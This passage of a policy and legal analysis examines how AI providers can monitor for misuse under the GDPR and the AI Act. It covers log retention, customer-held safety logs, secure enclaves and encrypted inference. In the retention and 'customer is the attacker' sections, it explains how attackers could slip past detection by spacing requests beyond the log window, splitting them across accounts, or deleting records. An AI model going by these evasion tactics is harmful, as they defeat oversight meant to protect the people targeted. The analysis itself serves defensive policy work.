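| Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents | August 2025, or August 2027 for older models | Arguable, for the gravest misuse |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Signatories monitor their models after release | Voluntary | No, not by itself |

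Articles 19 and 26(6) specify which logs to keep. If the hospital uses the model to decide which emergency patients doctors see first, its logs might record each recommendation and whether a nurse overrode it. The hospital will have a legal obligation to keep the logs it controls. That obligation doesn't help the provider find the attacker, who is using an ordinary coding service that is not high-risk. Even drafting the hospital's discharge letters with the model probably falls outside these duties, because it is a separate use from deciding who gets treatment first.

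Article 72 is looser because it requires a plan for collecting and analysing relevant data but leaves much of the choice of data to the developer. A developer could probably use it to justify examining why a triage system fails when someone enters false symptoms, but would find it much harder to use it to justify a general search for criminals among the system's users.

Article 55 of the AI Act is the provision most relevant to monitoring. It applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, and covers risks that arise from their use, but it doesn't mention prompts or logs. Recital 63 adds that the Act does not itself provide a legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically says so. Providers can argue that the AI Act only needs to supply the obligation, because the GDPR already makes legal obligation a ground for processing.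 Lewis Silkin's *EDPB guidelines on the DSA-GDPR interplay* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that regulators take a similar view of the DSA. In their view, the DSA creates no new legal basis, but processing that its express duties strictly require can rest on legal obligation. Those duties include the duties of very large platforms to assess and mitigate risks.

The final version of that guidance, the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in September, accepts that a platform's broad duty to protect children can be a legal obligation of this kind if the platform can show that the processing is necessary and proportionate. But it says platforms should not permanently store a user's age or age range on the basis of that duty alone. By analogy, Article 55 might support an automated check for someone building a biological weapon, but not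 storing everybody's prompts. Article 55 would be a weak basis for catching spammers. Even the attacker's break-in might not qualify if it threatens only one company, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail on how to comply with Article 55. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises the Code's Measure 3.5 as monitoring after release, through user feedback, dialogue with affected people and information about breaches. The Code also mentions privacy-preserving logging as one of several methods. Signing a voluntary code does not create a legal obligation, but a provider relying on legitimate interests can use the Code as evidence that monitoring serves a recognised purpose and that other companies consider the method necessary.

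EU lawmakers were more explicit in NIS2, the 2022 cybersecurity directive. Recital 121 says that covered organisations could rely on legal obligation as their ground for processing personal data to secure their networks, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. Some cloud companies that run AI models may be able to use this ground to protect their own systems, but it would not obviously cover monitoring for attacks on somebody else.

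### Health and beliefs in prompts

Monitoring the hospital's letters requires an exception under Article 9 as well as passing the balancing test. Monitoring ordinary chat may require an exception too, because a user might mention depression, a church or a trade union while asking for help with a spreadsheet.

In the Meta case, the Court held that the prohibition does not depend on whether the company intends to collect sensitive information, so it may still apply to a provider that is looking for attackers and has no interest in users' diagnoses. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when it collects them, the prohibition covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item. As Javadi and colleagues had anticipated, a provider may therefore have to treat large amounts of monitoring data as special category data.

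The best counterargument is based on how the Court treated search engines in *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019). The Court applied the prohibition on processing sensitive data within the limits of a search engine's responsibilities, powers and capabilities, so Google had to check a page for such data when someone asked for a link to be removed, not before listing it. An AI provider could argue that it also handles too much of other people's text to check in advance. But the case concerned links to pages that others had published, whereas a misuse detector deliberately examines what people type in private, so the analogy is weak.

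The other exceptions don't cover this monitoring. The exception for data that someone has manifestly made public doesn't apply to private prompts. The exception for legal claims might cover evidence about an attacker the provider has already found, but it is unlikely to cover searching every conversation in case a claim turns up. The exception for substantial public interest requires EU or national law with suitable and specific safeguards. Article 55 contains no such safeguards for the people whose data is in the prompts, so it probably doesn't meet this requirement, even if it is specific enough to be a legal basis.

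The EU has created an explicit exception for bias testing. The AI Act originally let developers of high-risk systems use special category data to detect and correct bias, under conditions that include strict access controls and deletion. The AI Omnibus has widened this exception through a new Article 4a, which ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes as permitting the deliberate use of sensitive data for this purpose. Roccia (2026), in *A view from Brussels*, reports that the article also covers systems that are not high-risk, where the use is "strictly necessary". A provider can therefore use data about religion to check whether its model treats Muslims unfairly, but no equivalent provision lets it process the same data to look for someone who plans to attack a mosque.

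This may only reflect which problem lawmakers had in mind, but it shows that they can write such an exception, with conditions.

### The proposed AI clause in the GDPR

The Digital Omnibus could change part of this. The European Commission proposed a new Article 88c to confirm that controllers can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Member states initially resisted. A compromise text of 15 April 2026 rejected the article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. iubenda reported that another compromise deleted it on 10 June, after ambassadors had failed to agree.

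Ireland took over the Council presidency in July, and by September a leaked draft contained the provision again as Article 88bis, according to ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement in which European teachers' unions opposed the provision. The Council included Article 88bis in the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October (ST 14756/26). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, although the German objections it describes concern cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

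noyb's *AI* (2026) says that Article 88bis would make AI companies' interests automatically override people's rights, and that its supposed safeguards only repeat existing duties. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German account of the text, says that the article refers to the existing legitimate interests basis, so companies' interests must still be balanced against people's rights. The Council also states that safeguards and the right to object apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. KIberblick's reading fits the structure of the GDPR better, because the balancing test is part of the provision that Article 88bis refers to. noyb may still be right about the practical effect if regulators and courts take the article as a sign that the balance should usually favour companies.

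Misuse monitoring is plausibly part of operating an AI model, so Article 88bis would help a provider show that it has a legitimate interest. It would be less helpful in showing that the provider needs full logs. If the right to object did apply regardless of the legal basis, relying on a legal obligation would lose one of its advantages.

The package contains a separate exception for special category data in AI, but the Council of the European Union has narrowed it. A Council paper proposed limiting it to incidental and residual processing. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that, for AI development, a later draft excluded data collected through prompts. KIberblick describes the October version as an exception for sensitive data left over in training data. The company must delete these data when it finds them or, if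 deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. That description does not fit a provider that stores diagnoses in order to search the surrounding text.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that its political groups were still far apart in early October.

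### Joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act

The EDPB and the Commission are also writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. In March 2026 an EU official said that the two bodies would not wait for the legislative changes before issuing them (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). Roccia reported in June that a first draft might come soon and a final version by the end of the year. No draft had appeared by early December.

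Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, told a conference in Dublin that the guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They may let organisations combine the GDPR's impact assessment and the AI Act's fundamental rights assessment in one document. She did not list misuse monitoring, but the accountability section could still address it, for instance by clarifying whether the AI Act's Article 55 can serve as a legal obligation under the GDPR. Until then, providers have to argue from guidance written for online platforms.

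## How long usage logs may be kept and who may hold them

A provider that has a legal basis for usage logging still has to delete the logs eventually. The storage limitation principle, in Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, ties how long logs may be kept to their purpose but sets no fixed limit. The controller has to choose a retention period, tell people what it is or how it will be decided, and justify the choice if a regulator asks. Recital 39 adds that the period should be a strict minimum.

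A provider looking for an attacker doesn't know in advance which old request will matter, so it is hard to decide how long it needs to keep its logs. The same decision is easy for a shop that needs an address to deliver a parcel, because it knows when the parcel has arrived.

### What a longer window catches

Suppose an attacker makes 60 linked requests, spread evenly over 90 days, and the provider's detector needs 15 of them to recognise the pattern. If the provider deletes its logs after 7 days, it holds at most about 5 of the requests at a time and misses the attack. If it keeps them for 30 days, it holds 20, which is enough. It would need to keep them for at least about 23 days to detect the attack.

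If the provider receives 10 million requests a day, it holds 70 million with a 7-day window and 300 million with a 30-day window. The attacker's 20 requests are one in every 15 million of the 30-day total, and nearly all the others come from people who have done nothing wrong.

An attacker who knows the window can also work more slowly. If the attacker spreads the same 60 requests over more than 120 days, no 30-day window will contain 15 of them. The provider could double the window and the attacker could slow down again, so detection alone sets no obvious limit on the window's length. Waiting does have disadvantages for the attacker, since companies repair software flaws and change stolen passwords.

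Some real attacks run across sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. This case supports comparing requests over time, but it doesn't show whether the comparison needs a week of logs or three months.

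### How long is necessary

The Court of Justice considered a similar problem in *Digi* (2022). Digi, a Hungarian internet company, had copied customers' data into a test database to fix a server fault. About a year and a half later, an ethical hacker found that the copy was still there. The Court accepted that a company could reuse customers' data for tests and repairs, but ruled that the company could not keep the copy after finishing them.

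A provider never finishes looking for attackers, so it has to justify a retention period by showing what each extra day of logs adds. A count of the confirmed attacks it would have missed with a window of 7, 14 or 30 days would be the best evidence, and stronger than a round number. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the current version of its retention policy, explains why the company compares requests over time but not why it chose 30 days. OpenAI also keeps ordinary business customers' logs for up to 30 days, so Anthropic may have chosen the figure partly out of industry habit.

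Regulators have accepted longer periods for other logs. The CNIL, the French data protection regulator, recommended in 2021 that organisations normally keep security logs for six months to a year. But those logs record who opened, changed or deleted something. Prompts reveal far more about people, so the recommendation is a poor argument for keeping prompts for a year.

A provider could set different retention periods for different data. It might keep the full text for 7 days, and a misuse score with a coded account number for 90. The scores would eventually cover all 60 of the attacker's requests, but an analyst could read only the last five or so. That may be too few to distinguish a break-in from an authorised security test. The method also fails if every request looks harmless enough to score close to zero.

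### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Some business customers avoid most of these questions by agreeing zero data retention (ZDR) with their provider, but ZDR has many exceptions. OpenAI's developer documentation limits it to approved customers and certain features. If a hospital uploads its discharge letters as stored files, OpenAI may keep them until someone deletes them, even under ZDR. The machines that run the model can also keep encrypted intermediate results computed from a prompt for up to 24 hours. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, because American law requires companies to report such material.

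OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models, after telling them in writing, and to apply one of two alternatives instead. Under "Private Retention", it stores content in encrypted logs that staff do not review unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which it uses only for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read whatever its classifiers flag.

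Anthropic's ZDR terms have broader exceptions, for complying with the law and for combating misuse or harm. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it may delete the software firm's prompts and still have a record that a classifier gave one of the firm's accounts a high score for hacking. If the account belongs to one developer, that record is personal data and needs its own retention period.

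### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In 2026 Anthropic decided that ordinary ZDR was not safe enough for its most capable models. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, on 29 March staff sent the company's leadership a report on retention. On 5 May, Anthropic said it had begun a major project to change its retention practices for certain future models.

Anthropic's new rule took effect on 9 June, with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. All prompts and outputs for these models had to be kept for 30 days, on every platform that offered them. Customers with zero data retention agreements had to switch retention on or stay with older models. Consumers noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. For customers who bought access through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company held the logs.

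Anthropic automatically deletes the logs after 30 days, except those that its safety systems have flagged or that the law requires it to keep. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the limit for flagged content at two years. This is harder to defend than the 30-day limit because a flag may be a mistake. A doctor's question about a poison should not stay in a security file for two years because a classifier wrongly flagged it. The storage limitation principle would require the provider to review flags promptly and delete any text flagged by mistake.

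Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to the same article. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles, refused to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions. In a risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention and could hurt its business if rivals did not adopt a similar one.

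### Leaving the logs with the customer

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic then wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which also leaves the case with the customer.

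| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who controls the keys | Which provider staff may read it | Who receives alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or a cloud company | The company storing it, though eligible customers can add their own keys | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag | Anthropic |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Customer | OpenAI's key is not enough if the customer adds its own | None | Customer in full, OpenAI in outline |
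| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI | Customer, as OpenAI described it in August | None, unless the law requires it | Customer in full, OpenAI in outline |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer | Customer | None | Customer |

OpenAI began rolling out its system on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's implementation guide. When the hospital sends a prompt, the model answers as usual and a classifier checks the exchange. If the classifier flags the exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the hospital's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the hospital must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy of the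 record.

OpenAI's software can then examine related records together. If it finds a pattern, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the suspected misuse and decides whether to act against the account. The hospital can investigate with its own records and can show some of them to OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

Because this system keeps only referred and sampled exchanges, it should hold far fewer than 300 million requests. It may also hold fewer of the attacker's requests. If the classifier refers half of them, a 30-day window contains 10, and a detector that needs 15 will miss the pattern. A detector might need fewer if the 10 are the most suspicious ones. But if every step of the attack looks harmless, the log will contain only the steps that happen to be sampled.

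Anthropic's system works on what the company calls a rolling window of traffic. The software firm's prompts and outputs go into the firm's own cloud storage, encrypted with the firm's keys, and neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies after the transfer. Anthropic's automated systems scan the stored conversations for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop biological weapons. When they find a pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which the firm's security team can collect from the firm's storage or feed into its other security software. Pogorelec explains that the case contains no prompts or responses.

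*Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) says that the firm's staff then read the flagged conversations and report back to Anthropic. Anthropic's September announcement says that flags go directly to the customer, but not whether Anthropic also receives a summary. Going by the announcement, Anthropic might learn less from an alert than OpenAI does. On Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stay in its environment, so Anthropic has less direct access to the evidence.

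Neither design clearly shortens the retention period. OpenAI's records last 30 days. The Stack reported in September that Anthropic's customers would store data under their own retention policies, but according to the DeepLearning.AI article, the 30-day requirement remains. Both could be true if 30 days is a minimum. The two systems show that a provider may not need to hold the text, but they are not evidence that detection works with less than a month of text.

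Another of Anthropic's decisions makes its original rule harder to justify. Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors with ZDR until the new system was ready, and *Covered Models* still described this temporary arrangement in late November. If detection requires stored text, part of that detection did not cover these customers for months. Anthropic can answer that it chose these customers individually, restricted them to their own internal business applications, and kept its real-time classifiers running. But a regulator could reasonably ask whether the same measures would be enough for other customers of the same kind.

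Both designs still require software to read the text. The DeepLearning.AI article objects that a promise about what employees can see does not cover what the company's systems can see. If the provider can change that software, the customer has to trust the provider not to make it copy the text. Secure enclaves and computation on encrypted data are meant to reduce the need for that trust.

Anthropic opened a public beta of its system on 23 November, with support for Microsoft's cloud still to come. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for September, and by late November its documentation referred customers to one. Anthropic's white paper accompanied the June rule and covers the security of the logs the company itself keeps. As of the DeepLearning.AI article in early September, neither company had published an independent audit.

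### When the customer is the attacker

Leaving the logs with the customer works well when the attacker has stolen the software firm's login. The firm is a victim, so it wants to know about the misuse, and it can tell faster than the provider whether a developer was really working at 3 a.m.

Leaving the logs with the customer works less well if the customer is a front company for a criminal group. With OpenAI's system, the provider at least receives a signal such as "cyber intrusion, high" and can close the account. But it cannot read the text to check whether the classifier was right, and the customer can choose to share only records that look innocent. With Anthropic's system, the customer receives the flag, investigates its own activity, and decides what to report. A customer that controls the storage could also delete records early or withdraw permission to decrypt them. OpenAI might be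 able to tell from its index that a record was missing, but not what it contained.

The providers can still use real-time classifiers to block dangerous requests, and Anthropic continues to apply its enforcement systems to traffic under ZDR. OpenAI can move a suspicious customer to Safety Retention and have staff read what its classifiers flag. But it has to notify the customer first, and a competent criminal would then stop or go elsewhere.

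An attacker might also struggle to get these terms, because both companies offer them only to eligible organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans. The attacker's two accounts under false names would probably leave ordinary logs with the provider. A real company with bad intentions is a harder case, and so is a dishonest member of a customer's security team, who would be among the first to see the alert.

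Separate storage can hide an attack even when every customer is honest. Suppose 7 of the 20 requests in the 30-day window come through the software firm's stolen login, and the other 13 through the two false accounts. A detector that examines each customer separately never finds 15 requests together. To connect the requests, the provider has to keep some data outside the customers' storage, such as scores, network addresses or embeddings. Those may be personal data when the provider holds them, so it still has to justify keeping some logs of its own.

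### Who is responsible for logs in the customer's storage

Moving the logs to the hospital does not stop the provider from being a controller, because the Court of Justice has held that an organisation can be a controller without access to the data. If OpenAI requires the hospital to keep records for 30 days, chooses which exchanges to record and decides what counts as misuse, it has made most of the important decisions. The hospital may be a joint controller with OpenAI, or a separate controller for its own investigations.

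Anthropic says that businesses have long monitored their own staff and now want help monitoring AI agents. Anthropic could therefore be only a processor when it looks for stolen logins at the software firm's request and hands over all the results, but probably not when it searches every customer's traffic for content about biological weapons. When Amazon runs the detector on Bedrock, the parties must also work out whose instructions Amazon is following.

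Even if the provider remains a controller, it has no central store of 300 million requests that could be stolen, and its employees cannot browse the text. Both facts help it in the balancing test for legitimate interests. But automated reading is still processing, and encryption does not provide a legal basis or an exception under Article 9.

The hospital must now also protect a second set of patients' data, describe it in its privacy notice and delete it on time. A large hospital can probably manage this, but a small company that sets up its cloud storage badly could leave its logs less secure than they would have been with Anthropic.

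### What the GDPR required and what customers wanted

The GDPR did not require providers to offer zero data retention (ZDR). A 30-day log of the software firm's account is probably lawful if the provider gives clear notice, restricts access and can show that it needs the logs. For the hospital, the main obstacle is that no exception covers searching diagnoses, which would also be a problem for a one-day log.

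Many of the objections to Anthropic's 30-day rule arose from concerns other than data protection law. The ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles are not personal data. The security chiefs of the largest American banks, which have their own regulators to satisfy, belong to one of the groups that helped design Anthropic's system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer, as saying that the bank helped shape the safeguards because its industry needed them. The data company Snowflake cited its promise of confidentiality to customers. These businesses might have refused the rule even without the GDPR.

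Contracts and the GDPR overlap when the software firm handles data on behalf of its clients. The firm is then their processor, and Article 28 requires their authorisation before it brings in another processor. Adding a company that stores prompts can therefore mean writing to every client. Anthropic's customers complained about this kind of work, and keeping the logs in cloud storage they already use avoids some of it.

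### Duties to keep logs for longer

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, Articles 19 and 26(6) will require some logs to be kept for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change that period.

The hospital may therefore need two retention schedules. It must keep its emergency triage system's record of each recommendation for at least six months, but that duty does not justify keeping every discharge letter in a misuse log for as long. If the provider writes the triage system's records to the hospital's storage, they are arguably logs under the hospital's control, and a 30-day expiry would be too short. The hospital would do better to keep a separate log of the triage decisions, without the rest of the text.

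Courts can also override a provider's deletion schedule. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

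OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved. The court then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

A lawsuit against a provider can therefore override its promise to delete logs after 30 days. The GDPR gave a user in France only partial protection. An American court order, like an American statute, cannot serve as the "legal obligation" basis for processing data under the GDPR, so OpenAI needed another legal basis, most plausibly its legitimate interest in obeying the court. The GDPR also lets a controller refuse to erase data that it needs for legal claims, but a copyright case seems unlikely to need every chat that European users had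 erased.

OpenAI said that the order did not affect ZDR customers, because it had never stored their data. Logs in a customer's storage are more exposed, because a court hearing a case against the customer could order it to preserve them. The DeepLearning.AI article notes that neither company has addressed whether someone suing the provider could obtain those logs. American evidence rules cover documents in a party's "possession, custody, or control", and a claimant could argue that a provider controls records its software can read. The provider's best reply would be that it cannot decrypt or export anything without the customer.

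### Requests for erasure

People can ask a controller to erase their personal data under Article 17, for instance because the controller no longer needs the data, or because they have objected to its processing and the controller has no overriding grounds to continue. The controller must reply without undue delay and normally within a month. A 30-day log will often have expired by then. The provider should not wait for the log to expire, but short retention makes erasure much easier than with a two-year archive.

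An attacker can also ask a provider to delete the logs of their activity. A provider that has found the break-in can refuse while it still needs the logs to keep the attacker out or to support a legal claim. It has less reason to refuse the same request from a developer whom it investigated and cleared.

If a patient makes a valid erasure request, the hospital must also erase the copy in its own misuse log. Article 17 makes no exception for a contract with OpenAI that forbids early deletion. The provider therefore needs a way to let customers delete individual records without treating every gap in the log as a sign of misuse, but a dishonest customer could exploit this.

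### Penalties for keeping data too long

The CNIL fined Discord, the American chat service, €800,000 in November 2022, partly because it had no written retention policy. Discord still held 2,474,000 accounts of French users who had not logged in for more than three years, and 58,000 that had been inactive for more than five. The fine also covered other failings, including weak password rules and the lack of an impact assessment. During the proceedings, Discord adopted a policy of deleting accounts after two years of inactivity, and the CNIL took its efforts into account when it set the amount.

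Discord's fine is more of a warning to providers that have never set a retention period than to those that have chosen 30 days. It would be most relevant to old classifier scores and flagged conversations, which a security team can easily forget because the main deletion schedule doesn't cover them.

In the United States, Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay a $25 million civil penalty over Alexa, its voice assistant. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and failed to remove written transcripts from all its databases when parents asked for deletion. Rules under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act allow a company to keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for. Amazon denied breaking the law. The settlement required the company to delete inactive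 child accounts and certain recordings, and restricted its use of data that parents had asked it to erase.

Amazon had justified keeping the recordings partly by saying they helped improve Alexa's speech recognition. Three of the commissioners replied that a company's wish to improve its algorithms does not override a legal ban on indefinite retention. An AI provider could make a similar argument for keeping old prompts, which help train better misuse detectors. Preventing attacks is a stronger reason than improving speech recognition, but the provider would still have to say when it will have learned enough from a prompt to delete it.

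## Running a model on data the provider cannot read

Even when customers hold the logs, they have to trust the provider's software. Encrypted inference is meant to replace some of this trust with hardware or mathematics. Companies use "private" to describe ordinary encryption, secure enclaves, and computing directly on encrypted data, but ordinary encryption does not stop the provider from reading a prompt.

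### Encryption in transit and at rest

When a doctor sends a prompt, the doctor's computer and the provider's server agree on a key. The computer encrypts the text, and the server decrypts it on arrival. The model then works on readable text in the server's memory. If the provider stores the prompt, it encrypts the text again before writing it to disk.

Ordinary encryption protects a hospital's prompts against someone who taps the network or steals a disk, but not against the provider, which has to decrypt each prompt to run the model. If the hospital holds the storage keys, the provider may be unable to open old logs, but the model still has to process readable text while it answers. Ordinary encryption therefore does not prevent misuse detection, because the provider can run any classifier on the decrypted prompt.

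### Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave is a protected part of the machine, and data is decrypted only inside it. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so an operator who controls the rest of the machine should see only encrypted data there. The user still needs evidence that the enclave is genuine and that its software doesn't copy prompts elsewhere. Remote attestation, a signed proof of which code is running, provides some of that evidence.

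Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes the process for a system that can summarise a user's unread messages. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. When the enclave starts, a security processor in the AMD chip calculates a hash of the software it loads. Any change to the software would change the hash.
2. The user's phone asks to connect and sends a fresh random number.
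3. The enclave creates a new public key and a matching private key. The chip signs a report that ties the public key and the random number to the software's hash. It signs with a key unique to that chip, which AMD certifies.
4. The phone checks the signature and AMD's certificate. It checks the random number, to rule out an old report, and confirms that the software appears in a log kept by another company, Cloudflare.
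5. If all the checks succeed, the phone encrypts the request so that only the enclave can decrypt it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
6. The enclave decrypts the request, runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and keeps no copy.

Attestation proves which program is running, but somebody still has to examine the program to check that it is harmless. Meta commits to releasing its program files to eligible researchers, but it keeps the models and their system prompts (standing instructions to a model) private. Outsiders can therefore see that Meta has replaced a model, but they can't tell what the new one does.

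The hardware also has weaknesses. Meta acknowledges that researchers have bypassed enclave protections in some circumstances. AMD does not claim to prevent some side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from the way a program uses shared hardware. The NVIDIA graphics processors that Meta describes do not encrypt their own memory or the links between them. To protect this data, Meta relies partly on the chips' packaging, the speed of the links and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them.

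### What Apple, Google and Meta have built

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's original technical post, *Private Cloud Compute*, requires the system to use personal data only to fulfil the user's request. Apple also left out remote shells and interactive debugging, which engineers normally use to look inside a running server, according to a passage quoted by the technology writer John Gruber (2024).

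The system first ran only on Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces an extension to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA graphics processors and Intel processors. In those data centres, attestation of any component that could leak user data if compromised depends on at least two independent hardware vendors, so one vendor's compromised key should not be enough for a user's device to accept a false attestation. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the Google machines in the system.

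Apple's announcement of the extension doesn't discuss abuse detection. The rule about fulfilling requests would probably allow a filter that checks a prompt as part of answering it. Keeping prompts to compare with later ones would be much harder to reconcile with that rule.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar system for its Gemini models. The user's device connects to an enclave, which passes the request through other attested servers to Google's own AI chips. Google says its staff cannot read user data even in an emergency. Users have to trust the provider more than they do with Meta's design, because Google's internal services check most of the attestations. Google publishes hashes of the programs, has had an outside auditor review the design, and plans to let experts inspect the attestation evidence.

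Google describes detecting attacks on the system itself, such as those by an intruder or a dishonest employee, but the technical paper does not mention screening prompts for misuse. Google's public announcement, *Private AI Compute*, says the new protection comes "in addition to our existing AI safeguards", which suggests that some filtering continues inside the protected area.

Meta gives the most information about screening. Some models inside its system may classify what users send, and the system is designed so that Meta cannot learn the results. It also hides the amount of traffic between the main program and the classifiers, because a change in volume could reveal that something was flagged. The software loads an "integrity database" and a list of thresholds for "integrity checks". Integrity is Meta's usual term for enforcing its content rules, but Meta's white paper doesn't specify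 what these checks look for. The security firm NCC Group (2025) included "Output Guard" models in its audit of the message summaries, so at least one model seems to check answers before users see them.

These checks can stop an answer without alerting Meta. That may be enough for a tool that summarises family messages. WhatsApp has since added Incognito Chat, which runs whole AI conversations on the same system, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*. Users can ask for many more harmful things in an open conversation than in a request for a summary.

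All three systems discard each request after answering it. An attacker who spread 60 linked requests over 90 days would look like a new user with each one. Google and Meta also keep users' identities separate from their prompts. One server checks that the user is entitled to the service and issues an anonymous token, and the enclave receives that token instead of the user's identity. The companies can use tokens to limit how many requests someone sends, but they cannot close an account because of a prompt's content.

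Some text can leave the enclave. If a WhatsApp user's question needs current information, the model writes a search query, and the system sends the query unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers and on to a search company. Meta lets users turn searching off and allows at most five queries per prompt, each limited to 100 characters, which is still enough for a patient's name and diagnosis.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

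Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it never decrypts. Suppose a model has two weights, 2 and 3, and a client wants to apply it to the inputs 5 and 4. The answer should be 2 × 5 + 3 × 4 = 22.

The Paillier scheme, from 1999, allows some arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It is additive, meaning that multiplying two encrypted numbers produces an encryption of their sum. Raising an encrypted number to a power multiplies the hidden number by the exponent, because it amounts to adding the number to itself repeatedly.

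1. The client chooses two secret prime numbers, 7 and 11, and publishes their product, 77. In calculations with encrypted numbers, both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 77², which is 5,929.
2. To encrypt a number m, the client picks a random number r and calculates (1 + 77m) × r⁷⁷. With r = 2, the input 5 becomes 4,792. With r = 3, the input 4 becomes 2,539.
3. The server receives 4,792 and 2,539. It applies its weights by calculating 4,792² × 2,539³, which leaves a remainder of 5,647, and sends that back.
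4. The client calculates 5,647³⁰, which leaves 3,389. It subtracts 1 and divides by 77 to get 44, then multiplies by 18 to get 792. Dividing 792 by 77 leaves a remainder of 22.

The numbers 30 and 18 in the last step come from the secret primes, so only the client can work them out. The server has applied its weights correctly but had access only to 4,792, 2,539 and 5,647. Anyone can factor 77, but real keys use products more than 600 digits long, which nobody is known to be able to factor.

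### Why a language model is much harder

An additive scheme is enough when the server multiplies encrypted inputs by weights it can read. A language model also has to multiply encrypted numbers by each other. For example, it relates the words in a prompt to one another by multiplying values that all come from the encrypted prompt.

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) supports addition and multiplication, but it allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server must refresh the encrypted data through a slow procedure called bootstrapping. A model also needs exponentials, division and square roots, which the usual scheme for this work cannot calculate directly. Engineers replace them with polynomials that are accurate only over a chosen range. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built an open-source system for running a language model under FHE, point out that a few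 unusually large values inside the model can widen that range and make the polynomials require more computation for every input.

Researchers often test these systems on Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024 that is tiny by current standards. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim et al., 2025) measured how long the model took to process a 128-token prompt (roughly 100 words) and produce the first token of an answer. On one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, this took 0.03 seconds without encryption and 370 seconds with it, about 12,000 times as long. On eight newer B200 processors, the encrypted run took 43 seconds. The encrypted calculation required 5,890 bootstraps. The encoded weights would have filled 112 terabytes, but compression reduced them to just under one.

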